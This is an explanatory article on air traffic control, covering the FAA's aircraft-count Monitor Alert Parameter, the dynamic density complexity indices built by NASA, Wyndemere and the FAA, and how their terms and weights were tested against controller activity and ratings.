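# Dynamic density and traffic complexity metrics as alternatives to aircraft counts

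## Air traffic sectors and the alert based on aircraft counts

Dynamic density is an index of how hard the air traffic in a block of airspace is to control. It is usually a weighted sum of the number of aircraft present and other measurements, called complexity terms, such as how many aircraft are changing altitude or flying close together. Researchers at NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and their contractors built several such indices from the mid-1990s onward because the FAA judged whether a controller would have too much to do mainly by counting aircraft, and the FAA's alert still uses a count. Organizations that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, now face a similar choice between counting and weighing, since a person with limited attention often has to review what the agents do.

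### Sectors, controllers and traffic managers

Air traffic management in the United States consists of air traffic control, which keeps aircraft separated at all times, and traffic flow management, which organizes aircraft into smooth and efficient streams (Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe, 1998, *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management*). For both purposes, the FAA divides the country's airspace among 22 regional centers. Each center's airspace has low, high and super-high layers, and each layer consists of several sectors, the basic units of control. A typical center has 20 to 50 sectors. One to three controllers work each sector, watching its traffic on radar, giving pilots instructions by radio and handing each aircraft over to the next sector as it leaves.

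Runways and gates limit how much traffic an airport can handle. High-altitude airspace rarely runs out of room. According to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, the usual limit there is the number of aircraft that controllers can safely manage.

Controllers deal with the aircraft already in their sector or about to enter it. Traffic managers limit or reroute traffic before it reaches the sector. The controller is responsible for safety, but the traffic manager has the first chance to change the controller's load, as Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke point out in *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, a study from the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the FAA.

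According to Hanson and colleagues, a traffic manager who expects an overload can ordinarily accept the high load for a short time, split the sector in two, or assign another controller to it. If these measures are not enough, the center can ask for restrictions on the traffic, such as requiring a minimum distance between successive aircraft on a route, holding flights at their departure airports, keeping aircraft circling, or sending some around the sector. Such restrictions delay flights and use extra fuel, and a ground delay works only on a flight that has not yet taken off. Traffic managers therefore need an early forecast of the load.

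### How the alert works

The forecast comes from the FAA's Traffic Flow Management System, a national computer system that predicts where flights will be from their flight plans, or from past patterns where no airline or pilot has yet filed a plan. Each sector has a number, its Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP). Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, set out the rule that connects the two:

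1. For each minute of a 15-minute period, the system forecasts how many aircraft will be in the sector.
2. It compares each of these counts with the sector's MAP.
3. If the count for any single minute exceeds the MAP, the system marks the whole 15-minute period with an alert.

The highest one-minute count thus stands for the entire 15-minute period. For example, if a sector has a MAP of 15 and a forecast of 16 aircraft at 12:06 but 14 in every other minute from 12:00 to 12:14, the system issues an alert for all 15 minutes. For airports, the system instead adds up all the arrivals or departures in the 15 minutes.

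On the traffic manager's display, a period is green when the forecast count is well below the MAP, yellow when it is near the MAP and red when it is above it. The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the section of the agency's orders that governs the alert, defines the MAP as a numerical trigger for notifying staff that efficiency may suffer. Facilities must look at least one hour ahead, and the recommended range is 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When an alert appears, traffic managers must analyze the period, but even a red alert does not close the sector. For a red alert, they notify the controllers' area of the expected impact and recommend an action. For a yellow alert, they do so only if their analysis points to a real loss of service. They also log each red alert with the action taken, if any, and keep the record for 45 days.

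### How the FAA set the number

For many years the MAP came from a short calculation, which the FAA has since replaced with a workload-based model. The older rule assumed that every aircraft takes 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, of a controller's time. Suppose that aircraft spend an average of T minutes in the sector and that N of them are there at any moment. About N new aircraft then enter every T minutes, and they need 0.6 × N minutes of work. The controller runs out of time when 0.6 × N equals T, which gives

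N = T / 0.6 = (5/3) × T.

For an average flight time of six minutes, the rule gives a MAP of 10, because ten aircraft at 36 seconds each take six minutes. The FAA's table ran from 5 aircraft for a flight time of three minutes to 18 for eleven minutes or more. Facilities could raise or lower the result by three, and by more through a further procedure.

Hanson and colleagues, who worked at the FAA and Metron Aviation, accept the logic of this calculation but object to using 36 seconds for simple and complex sectors alike. Where two streams of traffic merge, each aircraft needs more attention than that, so the rule sets the MAP too high. Where all the aircraft fly level in the same direction, each needs less, so the rule restricts traffic unnecessarily. Hanson and colleagues say the FAA used a uniform figure because it did not know how much time controllers spent on each aircraft, though it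 could easily measure how long aircraft stayed in each sector.

The MAP calculated from average flight time also depends on which week of data is used. When Hanson and colleagues repeated the calculation for Miami center sectors over seven weeks of the same season in 2015, the result differed by 1.9 aircraft on average and by 4.6 in one sector. They also compared the rule's results with the values the center actually used. In one sector, the average flight took 15.5 minutes and the rule gave the maximum of 18, but Miami had set the MAP at 10. In another, the average was 6.3 minutes and the rule gave about 10.6, but Miami had set 15. Hanson and colleagues did not have the center's reasons, but they infer that local traffic managers had corrected the formula from experience. This fits the flight times, which were very uneven in the first of these sectors and uniform in the second.

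If that inference is right, a MAP already included a judgment about how difficult a sector's traffic tends to be in general, but traffic changes from hour to hour. FAA policy lets facilities adjust the MAP for storms, turbulence or equipment failures. Traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that in practice people often lowered the limit in their own minds and left the number in the system unchanged.

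### Faults of the peak count

Even with a well-chosen MAP, the alert depends on the highest one-minute count in each 15-minute period, which does not show how long an overload lasts. A single minute of overload triggers the same alert as fifteen, although controllers can usually handle the single minute. Gilbo and colleagues, describing research at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, give an example from real forecasts for a sector with a MAP of 15. The rule put seven of nine consecutive 15-minute periods on alert, one of them because of a single isolated minute.

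The alert can also switch on and off repeatedly. The system updates its forecasts every minute, and when the expected peak is close to the MAP, a shift of one or two flights is enough to change the alert's color, which gives the traffic manager one more thing to check. Masalonis and colleagues had criticized the peak count for this sensitivity in 2003, because small changes in when a few flights enter or leave a sector change the peak without changing the sustained work.

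The length of an alert also depends on where the overload falls relative to the fixed boundaries of the 15-minute periods. Two overloaded minutes at 12:13 and 12:14 fall in one period and produce a 15-minute alert. If the same overload came one minute later, at 12:14 and 12:15, it would fall in two periods and produce a 30-minute alert, although the traffic would be no worse.

The complaints in the Volpe paper came from traffic managers and controllers at a range of FAA facilities, so they reflect working experience but don't show how often the alert misleads. All of them concern how the rule reduces a series of minute-by-minute counts to one alert. A different rule can fix this and still use aircraft counts. Gilbo and colleagues proposed one based on patterns of overloaded minutes.

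Equal counts can also mean very different amounts of work, and none of these repairs corrects that. Twelve aircraft cruising at separate altitudes on parallel routes may need little from the controller beyond a greeting and a handover. If some of the twelve are climbing through the altitudes of others while two streams converge, the controller has to watch many pairs of aircraft and intervene between several of them. Masalonis and colleagues attribute the vast differences in workload possible at the same count to the mix of traffic, its flows and the weather.

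Counting over a longer period does not solve this problem, because flights spend different amounts of time under control. In *The Combination of Flight Count and Control Time as a New Metric*, a study for the FAA, Mills (1998) examined ten days of recordings from the Seattle center. The center handled similar numbers of commercial piston-engine and military turboprop flights per hour, but it controlled the military flights for an average of 52 minutes and the commercial ones for 32. Mills suggested multiplying the number of flights by their time under control, which accounts for duration but not for what the aircraft are doing.

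### Free flight and the first idea of dynamic density

The term dynamic density came out of a plan to loosen control over aircraft routes. In the early 1990s airlines were losing time and fuel because fixed airways seldom ran straight between cities and procedures delayed or prevented safe changes of route. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) traces the resulting proposal, free flight, to pressure from the airlines from 1994 onward. Pilots would choose their own path and speed, and controllers would restrict them only for specific reasons, such as keeping aircraft apart or not exceeding an airport's capacity.

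Fixed airways keep traffic orderly, so a controller knows where to expect trouble. Under free flight, without those airways, aircraft might bunch in unexpected places. Most versions of the plan therefore kept some airspace under ordinary control, and dynamic density was meant to determine where and when. As Masalonis and colleagues describe the original idea, the index would identify traffic complex enough to require a return to centralized control at that place and time.

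The idea appeared in the *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation* (1995) from RTCA, an advisory body in which industry and government develop joint recommendations to the FAA. An appendix to *National Airspace System* (1998), a review by GAO, the congressional auditing office, reproduces the recommendations. RTCA recommended that the FAA enhance or replace the existing alert and include a way to measure controller workload and complexity. It also recommended tools to measure and predict dynamic density and, for 1998 to 2000, sectors that could change with the traffic. Mills connects the last two recommendations because the FAA could use a forecast of dynamic density to decide when to redraw sector boundaries during the day. The agency already used a complexity formula in its yearly review of sectors, but that formula described typical peak traffic and could not track the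 traffic on a particular afternoon.

RTCA did not settle what the index should measure. Mills quotes its report as defining dynamic density as "the projected workload and safety of future traffic in an operational environment." Kopardekar and Magyarits, in *Dynamic Density*, a later account of the FAA's research program, quote a different phrase from the same report, "the essential factors affecting conflict rate." A conflict here is a predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft. The conflict rate depends on the traffic, but workload also depends on the controller, so an index could track one well and the other badly. The FAA and NASA research concentrated on controller workload. It continued beyond its original purpose because an alert that misjudges difficulty is a problem whether or not pilots choose their own routes.

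### Taskload, workload and explained variance

Taskload is the work that traffic demands of a controller, measured by things like the number of aircraft to accept, conflicts to resolve and altitude changes to approve. Workload is the effort the controller experiences in meeting those demands. A trainee and a veteran with identical traffic have the same taskload but probably different workloads. *The complexity construct in air traffic control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995) reviews the earlier literature and likewise distinguishes complexity from workload. It divides complexity into that of the sector, which stays largely fixed, and that of the traffic, and proposes a model of how these factors relate to the controller's workload.

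An index calculated from radar data can measure taskload at best. To test whether it is also related to workload, researchers compare it with controllers' ratings of difficulty or with counts of their actions, such as radio calls. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, R. It is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together in an exact straight-line relation, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The square of R is the explained variance, the share of the variation in the ratings or actions that the index accounts for. An R of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an explained variance of only 0.25.

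Sridhar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between dynamic density and controllers' activity in a sector of the Denver center. Dynamic density therefore accounted for about three quarters of the variation in activity (0.86² = 0.74). The result comes from only one sector, and the researchers had smoothed both series, which tends to raise a correlation by removing short-term scatter.

A complexity index could correlate strongly with workload even if its added terms contributed nothing, because the index includes the aircraft count and a sector with more aircraft usually has more climbs, more turns and more pairs of aircraft close together. A fairer test is how much the added terms explain beyond the count. *Dynamic Density* (Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues, 1998), the NASA study behind the Denver index, reported that with every term given the same weight, the index accounted for an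 average of 22% of the variance in controllers' activity that the count alone did not account for.

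## How a dynamic density index is built and weighted

To build a dynamic density index, researchers choose the complexity terms, define which aircraft count toward each one, and decide how much weight to give each term relative to the aircraft count. Four US groups made these choices differently. Laudeman and colleagues at NASA built an index and tested it at the Denver center. Wyndemere, a Colorado company, built another for NASA and described it in *An Evaluation of Air Traffic Control Complexity* (1996). The FAA's Technical Center and its contractor Titan Systems built a third, and the NASA researchers Chatterji and Sridhar built a fourth. Kopardekar and Magyarits list the terms of all four indexes, which they later compared with controllers' ratings.

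### What the terms measure

Laudeman and colleagues found their terms by interviewing three current controllers from the Oakland center and two former controllers. They wanted a computer to update the index in real time, so they accepted only factors that it could calculate from radar tracks or derive from them, such as predicted conflicts. This left eight terms. For each two-minute interval, the computer counted the aircraft in the sector that met each of these conditions, with distances in nautical miles:

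| Term | Aircraft that count toward it |
|---|---|
| Heading change | Turned by more than 15 degrees during the interval |
| Speed change | Changed airspeed by more than 10 knots or 0.02 Mach |
| Altitude change | Climbed or descended by more than 750 feet |
| Closeness, 0–5 miles | Had their nearest neighbor within 5 miles at the end of the interval |
| Closeness, 5–10 miles | Had their nearest neighbor 5 to 10 miles away |
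| Near conflict | Had a predicted conflict with an aircraft less than 25 miles away |
| Middle-distance conflict | Had a predicted conflict with an aircraft 25 to 40 miles away |
| Distant conflict | Had a predicted conflict with an aircraft 40 to 70 miles away |

An aircraft can count toward several terms at once, for example if it turns while climbing. The closeness terms leave out aircraft in a predicted conflict, so that the same pair does not count twice.

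The conflict terms depend on a forecast. NASA's software extended each aircraft's path 20 minutes ahead and predicted a conflict if two aircraft would come within 10 miles horizontally while less than 2,000 feet apart vertically, or less than 1,000 feet apart vertically if they were below 29,000 feet. The 25, 40 and 70 miles in the table are the current distances between the two aircraft, not how closely they are predicted to pass.

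The eight terms measure three things: changes of course, speed or altitude; how close aircraft are to each other; and predicted conflicts. Together, the three other indices measure these in more detail, and two of them, Wyndemere's and the FAA's, also include the shape and boundaries of the sector.

When aircraft climb or descend, the controller can no longer treat each altitude separately. Wyndemere interviewed ten controllers, supervisors and traffic managers at the Denver center, who generally agreed that more climbs and descents make a sector harder. They expected a smaller effect in sectors that mainly handle arrivals or departures. One added that the work gets slightly easier again as the share of climbing or descending aircraft approaches 100%, because all the aircraft then behave alike. A simple count of altitude changes cannot reflect this drop in difficulty.

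Wyndemere's index also includes the variety of headings and speeds among the aircraft, which is separate from how much each aircraft changes its own heading or speed. If ten aircraft hold steady courses in ten different directions, the heading-change term is zero, but the controller has many crossing paths to check. If all ten fly in much the same direction, the controller can treat them as a stream and mainly watch the spacing. Chatterji and Sridhar count climbing, level and descending aircraft separately and include the variation in speed, both on its own and relative to the average speed.

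**Closeness.** Laudeman's team measured the distance to the nearest neighbor in three dimensions. Altitude hardly affects this distance because 2,000 feet is only a third of a nautical mile, so two aircraft that cross 2,000 feet apart vertically count as close even though they are safely separated. Wyndemere's index adds one point for each pair of aircraft that the software predicts will come within 8 miles of each other and half a point for each pair between 8 and 13 miles apart. The Denver specialists supplied these limits. A controller would act at 8 miles and watch the pair more carefully at 13 miles. Chatterji and Sridhar measure horizontal and vertical separation in separate terms. *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload* (Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues, 2018) reports that they use the inverse of the distance, so the score rises as aircraft get closer.

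**Conflicts.** Laudeman's three conflict terms differ only in distance, but conflicts at the same distance can be easy or hard to resolve. The other indices add:

- *The convergence angle.* The Denver specialists found conflicts easiest when the paths cross at 90 degrees and hardest when they converge at a shallow angle, because the aircraft then stay near each other for longer. They also rated head-on conflicts as hard. Wyndemere's score for a conflict is therefore 1 at zero degrees, falls toward 90 degrees and returns to 1 for a head-on meeting. The FAA index has a term for the difficulty of noticing a shallow convergence, and Chatterji and Sridhar have one for the difficulty of resolving a conflict at a given crossing angle.
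- *Room to maneuver.* The FAA index includes the options for moving aircraft out of a conflict. Wyndemere counts the other aircraft within 10 miles and 2,000 feet of the place where the conflict will occur, since each of them may block a solution.
- *Urgency.* Chatterji and Sridhar use the time left before a conflict. One of their terms is the share of aircraft with less than 600 seconds to go. The FAA index compares the distance between conflicting aircraft with the minimum distance they must keep.

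**Sector shape and boundaries.** A controller may receive an aircraft only shortly before a conflict just inside the sector, and may have to agree on a solution with the neighboring sector's controller. Wyndemere therefore gives one point to a conflict within 10 miles of the boundary and half a point to one within 20 miles, and separately counts all aircraft near the boundary. The FAA index has two terms for this coordination, based on an aircraft's distance from the boundary before its handover.

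Designers often draw a sector long and narrow to fit its main flow of traffic. The Wyndemere index measures how far traffic departs from that flow by squaring the angle between each aircraft's heading and the sector's long axis, with more weight in narrower sectors. The FAA index instead uses the sector's volume, whether it is a high or low sector, and the type of facility. Neither NASA index has a term of this kind.

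The FAA index also includes the square of the aircraft count. A sector with 10 aircraft has 45 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190, so the number of pairs a controller might have to check grows much faster than the number of aircraft.

Smith, Scallen and colleagues (1998) used the name dynamic density for collision risk rather than controller workload. Their paper, *An Index of Dynamic Density*, proposed a formula for that risk and also had FAA sponsorship.

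### Adding the terms together

Laudeman and colleagues multiply each term by a weight, W, and add the results to the aircraft count:

Dynamic density = W₁ × (heading changes) + W₂ × (speed changes) + … + W₈ × (distant conflicts) + (aircraft count)

They chose this form in advance and did not test others. Under this form, a fifth turning aircraft adds as much difficulty as the first, and a turn adds as much in a crowded sector as in a nearly empty one.

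Wyndemere tested this simple sum by asking the ten Denver specialists to rate complexity factors from 0 to 10, first singly and then in pairs. Some answers made little sense. Pairs of aircraft climbing and descending through the same altitude scored 7.2, but the same factor combined with restricted airspace scored only 4.8, although avoiding restricted airspace should make the work harder. The researchers suspected that the specialists had imagined different situations for the combined question. They kept the sum and, where two factors clearly interacted, combined them into a single term, such as the one for headings and sector shape.

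A more flexible formula might not help much. In *Subjective Air Traffic Complexity Estimation Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Andraši, Radišić and colleagues found that neural networks, which can learn interactions between factors, estimated complexity about as well as linear models.

Wyndemere's formula differs from Laudeman's in how it treats time. Controllers plan ahead, so an aircraft that will descend in ten minutes may already require thought. For lasting traffic features, such as density or the variety of headings, Wyndemere takes the highest value expected over the next 10 minutes, however long that value lasts. For most events, such as conflicts, it adds up the values expected at each step over the next 15 minutes, because the controller has to deal with each event separately.

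### The Denver study

In September 1997, Laudeman and colleagues tested their index on working controllers at the Denver center. They measured workload by counting actions, which an observer could see without disturbing the controllers. The observer sat behind the controller with a laptop and pressed a key for each of nine kinds of event. Four were radio events: calls started by the controller, calls started by a pilot, requests to repeat a missed call, and pilots' mistakes in reading back instructions. The other five were events on the radar display, such as zooming, showing an aircraft's route, or a pair of aircraft flashing as a possible conflict. For the analysis, the researchers counted each radio exchange as two communications.

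They had first checked the four observers against one another in a busy sector of the Oakland center. Over six 45-minute sessions, pairs of observers agreed on 85% to 96% of events.

The study covered four high-altitude sectors with a mix of arriving, departing and passing traffic. The researchers collected 24.5 hours of data in 18 periods, each lasting half an hour to two hours, during the morning or evening rush. For each two-minute interval, they compared the number of recorded actions with the aircraft count and with dynamic density. At this stage every term had a weight of 1, so the index was the aircraft count plus the eight other counts.

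Averaged over the periods, the correlation with controller activity was 0.74 for dynamic density and 0.57 for the aircraft count. Dynamic density therefore explained 55% of the variance in activity and the count alone 33%, which is the source of the 22-point gain. The index had the higher correlation in 17 of the 18 periods. The size of the gain varied a great deal, as four of the periods show:

| Sector (period) | Correlation of activity with dynamic density | Correlation of activity with aircraft count |
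|---|---|---|
| Sector 9 (14) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sector 28 (10) | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Sector 17 (2) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Sector 17 (9) | 0.45 | 0.49 |

In period 10, the index was a fairly good guide to activity, while the aircraft count was nearly useless. In period 2, neither helped much. The index reached 0.79 in one period in sector 17, so the sector's design alone doesn't explain the weak results.

The complexity terms mostly measured different things. Altitude change and speed change had a correlation of 0.50, which is expected because aircraft often change speed when they climb or descend. All other pairs had correlations below 0.3.

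### What a count of actions leaves out

The recorded actions measure what controllers did, which is only part of their workload. Wyndemere had objected to this kind of measure a year earlier. A count of actions can rate a routine task as harder than one that takes more thought. A controller who has guided aircraft around restricted airspace hundreds of times hardly has to think about it, but may still give many instructions and make many computer entries. Fitting one more aircraft into a line of arrivals may take a single short instruction, but the controller must first work out where a gap will open and how to create it.

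In one of Wyndemere's simulations, almost all the aircraft approached the same small area at the same altitude and time. The controller gave only 15 heading instructions in ten minutes, which would usually be light work, but two aircraft came within 5 miles of each other, closer than the rules allow. The researchers had asked him to think aloud, which may have contributed to the error, but they also suspected that he was near the limit of his abilities.

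Even controllers' actions can be hard to record. Wyndemere's researchers saw controllers give more instructions when simulated pilots were free to choose their own paths, but the simulator's log showed no significant increase. The people playing the pilots typed in only instructions that changed an aircraft's path, so the log omitted precautionary ones, such as telling an aircraft to stay at or above its present altitude.

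Some radio work is also unrelated to the complexity terms. Laudeman and colleagues noticed that in bad weather the pilots of almost every aircraft entering a sector asked for a report on turbulence ahead. These calls raised the activity count without changing the radar tracks, and the researchers suggest this is one likely reason much of the variance remained unexplained.

An error in the other direction is also possible, since part of the agreement between index and activity may be automatic. When a controller radios an aircraft to turn, that one instruction can add to the activity count and, moments later, to the heading-change term for the same two minutes. Laudeman and colleagues link the high weight of that term to arriving aircraft that controllers were turning toward their entry points for landing. The correlation therefore shows that the index followed the work controllers were doing,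 but it is weaker evidence that the index could have predicted that work.

### Three ways to set the weights

With unit weights, a turning aircraft and a near conflict add the same amount. Laudeman and colleagues tried two ways of improving on this.

The first was multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sum closest to the observed activity. Weights that fit one set of data well may do so partly by chance, so the researchers calculated the weights from 364 of their 729 two-minute intervals and tested them on the other 365.

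The second method was to survey controllers. Through their union, 65 controllers at the Oakland center rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much work each kind of aircraft causes. A score of 1 meant accepting an aircraft and handing it on with no other service, and 5 meant the most demanding aircraft short of an emergency. The researchers fixed the weight of the aircraft count at 1.

| Term | Regression weight | p-value | Controllers' mean weight (standard deviation) |
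|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft count | 0.79 | below 0.01 | 1.00 (fixed) |
| Heading change | 2.17 | below 0.01 | 2.40 (0.88) |
| Speed change | 0.15 | 0.73 | 2.45 (0.92) |
| Altitude change | 0.88 | 0.08 | 2.94 (0.98) |
| Closeness, 0–5 miles | 1.02 | 0.07 | 2.45 (1.23) |
| Closeness, 5–10 miles | 1.18 | below 0.01 | 1.83 (0.99) |
| Near conflict | 0.10 | 0.89 | 4.00 (1.09) |
| Middle-distance conflict | 1.85 | 0.01 | 3.00 (1.06) |
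| Distant conflict | 1.85 | below 0.01 | 2.11 (1.02) |

The p-value is the probability of a weight at least this far from zero if the term in fact had no relation to activity. Researchers usually ask for a value below 0.05. Laudeman and colleagues kept the two terms that narrowly missed this limit and dropped speed change and near conflicts, which left the equation

Dynamic density = 2.17 × (heading changes) + 1.85 × (middle-distance conflicts) + 1.85 × (distant conflicts) + 1.02 × (closeness, 0–5 miles) + 1.18 × (closeness, 5–10 miles) + 0.88 × (altitude changes) + 0.79 × (aircraft count)

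The equation makes sense only if these weights apply to plain counts of aircraft. The NASA report calls the weights normalized, which usually means they apply to measurements expressed in standard deviations, but they are too large for that given how weakly the terms correlate with one another. With counts, each additional turning aircraft was associated with about two more recorded actions in two minutes, other things being equal.

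On the 365 test intervals, the correlation with activity was 0.71 for the regression weights (50% of variance explained), 0.67 for unit weights (45%) and 0.65 for the controllers' weights (42%). These percentages are not comparable with the 55% reported earlier, which comes from an average over separate periods. The test set pools intervals from all sectors and periods, so differences between sectors and between periods add to the variance to be explained.

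Most of the index's success seems to come from the terms it includes rather than from how they are weighted. Regression weights explained only about five percentage points more than unit weights, and weights based on the judgment of 65 controllers did slightly worse than unit weights. Laudeman and colleagues do not give the correlation of the plain aircraft count for the test intervals, so the results don't show how much the final equation improved on the count there. They also don't explain how they assigned intervals to the two halves. If neighboring intervals from the same busy hour ended up in both, the test was less demanding than it appears.

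The controllers' individual answers differed widely, with standard deviations of about 1 on a five-point scale. The survey may also have led to some work being counted twice. A controller who gave a turning aircraft 2.4 may have meant all the work it causes, including the basic work of accepting it and handing it on, but the equation adds the 2.4 to a point the aircraft has already received for being in the sector.

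A weight that works in one group of sectors can fail in another. Speed change had almost no relation to activity in the four Denver sectors, but Laudeman and colleagues warned that it might matter in low-altitude sectors, where arriving aircraft slow to land. Masalonis and colleagues later chose 12 measures for traffic management, and speed change was the only one of Laudeman's eight terms they kept, according to the list given by Roychoudhury and colleagues.

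Wyndemere combined regression with judgment. The ten Denver specialists worked or watched simulated traffic, then rated each complexity factor and the overall complexity. The researchers used 81 sets of ratings to calculate how much each factor contributed to the overall rating. The factor ratings explained 77% of the variance in the overall rating, but predicting a person's overall rating from the same person's factor ratings is much easier than predicting activity from radar data.

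The regression gave negative weights to two factors, nearness to the boundary and variety of speeds, implying that they made traffic easier. Wyndemere rejected these weights because the specialists had said the opposite and there was too little data. It then ran the formula on recorded traffic and adjusted it. For nine of the twelve terms, the final weight is about 0.7 times the regression weight. The weight for variety of speeds ended at zero, the weight for nearness to the boundary went from −0.14 to +0.20, and the weight for uncertainty about what pilots intend to do rose from 0.05 to 0.26.

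That last change affected one of the study's main findings. Wyndemere compared ordinary traffic with simulated free flight and found free flight more complex in 971 cases and less complex in 145. For aircraft density and closeness alone, the cases split almost evenly. The uncertainty term is by definition zero under ordinary procedures and positive under free flight, so raising its weight increased free flight's complexity score regardless of the traffic. The specialists rated uncertainty the most important factor, at an average of 7.9 out of 10, so the higher weight had some basis, but the size of the gap between 971 and 145 still depends partly on the researchers' choice of weight.

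### An example with ten aircraft

If ten aircraft cruise through a sector at steady speed and altitude, all more than 10 miles apart and with no predicted conflicts, only the aircraft count contributes to the index. With the regression weights, the index is 10 × 0.79 = 7.9.

Now suppose that three of the ten are turning and four are changing altitude. Two are between 5 and 10 miles from their nearest neighbor, and another two, 30 miles apart, are in a predicted conflict with each other. The aircraft count is still ten. The three sets of weights give:

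| Contribution | Unit weights | Regression weights | Controllers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 aircraft in the sector | 10 | 7.90 | 10.00 |
| 3 turning | 3 | 6.51 | 7.20 |
| 4 changing altitude | 4 | 3.52 | 11.76 |
| 2 at 5–10 miles from a neighbor | 2 | 2.36 | 3.66 |
| 2 in a middle-distance conflict | 2 | 3.70 | 6.00 |
| Total | 21 | 23.99 | 38.62 |
| Total divided by the score for steady cruise | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

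The totals are on different scales, so the columns can be compared only in the last row. The second situation is harder by all three indices, but by different amounts. It is equivalent to 21 aircraft in steady cruise with unit weights, about 30 with the regression weights, and almost 39 with the controllers' weights. The difference would matter to anyone setting a limit.

Much of the disagreement comes from the four altitude changes. They are the largest addition under the controllers' weights but add less than the turns or the conflict under the regression weights. A sector full of climbing aircraft could therefore be over a limit under the controllers' weights and well under it with the regression weights.

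### The problem of near conflicts

The two methods' weights differ most for near conflicts. Controllers gave them the highest weight of any term, 4.00, and regression gave them the lowest, 0.10. Laudeman's team then dropped the term, so the final equation's score can fall as danger becomes more immediate. Suppose the two conflicting aircraft in the example fly on until they are 20 miles apart and still in conflict. They no longer count toward the middle-distance term, and no other term counts their conflict because the closeness terms exclude aircraft in conflict. The score falls from 24.0 to 20.3. With the controllers' weights, it rises from 38.6 to 40.6.

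Laudeman and colleagues offer rarity as a possible explanation. Two converging aircraft seldom get within 25 miles of each other while a controller is watching both, because the controller usually separates them earlier. Regression estimates the weights of rare events poorly because it minimizes the total error over all intervals. If near conflicts had occurred in, say, 4 of the 364 intervals, even a badly wrong weight would have added little to that total, and a few unusual minutes could have decided the result. A weight near zero can therefore mean either that the event causes no work or that the data contain too few cases to tell.

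The test on the second half of the data could not reveal this problem. If near conflicts are rare in both halves, an index that ignores them can still correlate well with activity because it measures ordinary traffic accurately. But alerts are meant for the unusual minutes, when errors matter most.

Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. Dividing the weight for near conflicts by its published test statistic gives a standard error of about 0.7, almost the same as for middle-distance conflicts. If near conflicts had been much rarer, their standard error should have been much larger. An approximate 95% range for the weight runs from −1.3 to 1.5, well below the controllers' value even after adjusting for the different scales. The true range is probably wider, because successive two-minute intervals resemble one another and so contain less information than independent ones. Near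 conflicts still seem to have come with few extra actions.

This could happen because the observers counted actions such as keystrokes and radio calls. A controller who sees a conflict coming may give the necessary instructions while the aircraft are still 25 to 70 miles apart, which fits the high regression weights for conflicts at those distances. Once the aircraft are nearer, the controller may mainly watch to check that the solution works, which takes attention but no keystroke or radio call. The forecast's wide margin may also have contributed. It flagged any pair expected to pass within 10 miles, twice the distance that controllers had to maintain, so some of the pairs may have needed no action. The study did not test either explanation.

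Sridhar and colleagues wrote that rare but critical events, such as two aircraft getting too close or a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly, place a heavy mental load on controllers, and they called for measures that would reflect it. Their comparison with controller activity, which produced the correlation of 0.86, used the controllers' weights, including the 4.00 for near conflicts. Those weights had done worst in the earlier test.

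### Definitions that changed without notice

Sridhar and colleagues took the weights from the Denver study but define several terms differently. In the Denver study, an aircraft counts toward a conflict term only if the software predicts a conflict. In their paper, it counts if another aircraft is within the stated horizontal distance and less than 2,000 feet away vertically, or 1,000 feet at lower altitudes. Kopardekar and Magyarits repeat the new wording, and neither paper comments on the change.

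The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose two of the ten cruising aircraft in the example fly at the same altitude on parallel courses 30 miles apart. They will never meet, so the score stays at 7.9 under the original definition. Under the later one, both count toward the middle-distance term and the score rises to 11.6. Two aircraft that have already passed each other and are flying apart would also count. The regression weight of 1.85 came from data on predicted conflicts, and there is no reason to expect it to suit aircraft that are merely in the same area.

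Sridhar and colleagues may have shortened the description without changing the calculation, since they worked with the same NASA software, which could predict conflicts. But anyone who built the index from their paper would get a different one.

Sridhar and colleagues also measure each term over one minute instead of two but keep the old limits. An aircraft climbing at 500 feet per minute gains 1,000 feet in two minutes, which counts as an altitude change, but only 500 feet in one minute, which does not. The closeness terms originally excluded aircraft in a predicted conflict. The later definition excludes "violations" instead, which suggests it leaves out only pairs that are already too close.

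Wyndemere's index changed in a similar way. Its heading term originally measured how much the aircraft's directions differed from one another. Kopardekar and Magyarits describe it as a count of aircraft changing direction, which would make it almost the same as Laudeman's heading-change term.

By 2018 several versions were in circulation. Roychoudhury and colleagues print the original conflict terms in one table and the later ones elsewhere, without noting the difference. Another of their tables counts pairs of aircraft where the original counts aircraft, so an isolated pair adds one to the term instead of two, and four aircraft all close together add six instead of four. They also list the speed-change limit as 0.002 Mach, which is a tenth of the original figure and probably a misprint.

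These differences affect how far later tests apply to the index from the Denver study. If Kopardekar and Magyarits calculated the conflict terms as they describe them, they compared controllers' ratings with a different index from the one Laudeman's team had tested.

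## How well the indices match controllers' ratings

Laudeman and colleagues compared their index with a count of controllers' actions. The FAA and NASA then compared all four indices with controllers' ratings of how hard the traffic was. A rating can reflect mental effort that a count of actions misses. But people use rating scales differently, so some of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with the traffic.

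### The field study at four centers

The FAA's Technical Center led the study, working with Titan Systems, NASA, MITRE and Metron Aviation, which by then represented Wyndemere's index. Kopardekar and Magyarits reported the results in 2002 and again in 2003. After a trial run at the Denver center in October 1999, the researchers collected 72 half-hour samples of traffic from 36 high and low sectors at the Denver, Atlanta, Cleveland and Fort Worth centers. Seventy-two controllers and supervisors watched replays of the samples and rated the complexity every two minutes, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). Up to three controllers and three supervisors rated each sample, according to Masalonis and colleagues, who used the same data. The researchers collected more than 6,400 ratings out of a possible 6,480 (72 samples × 15 rating times × 6 people).

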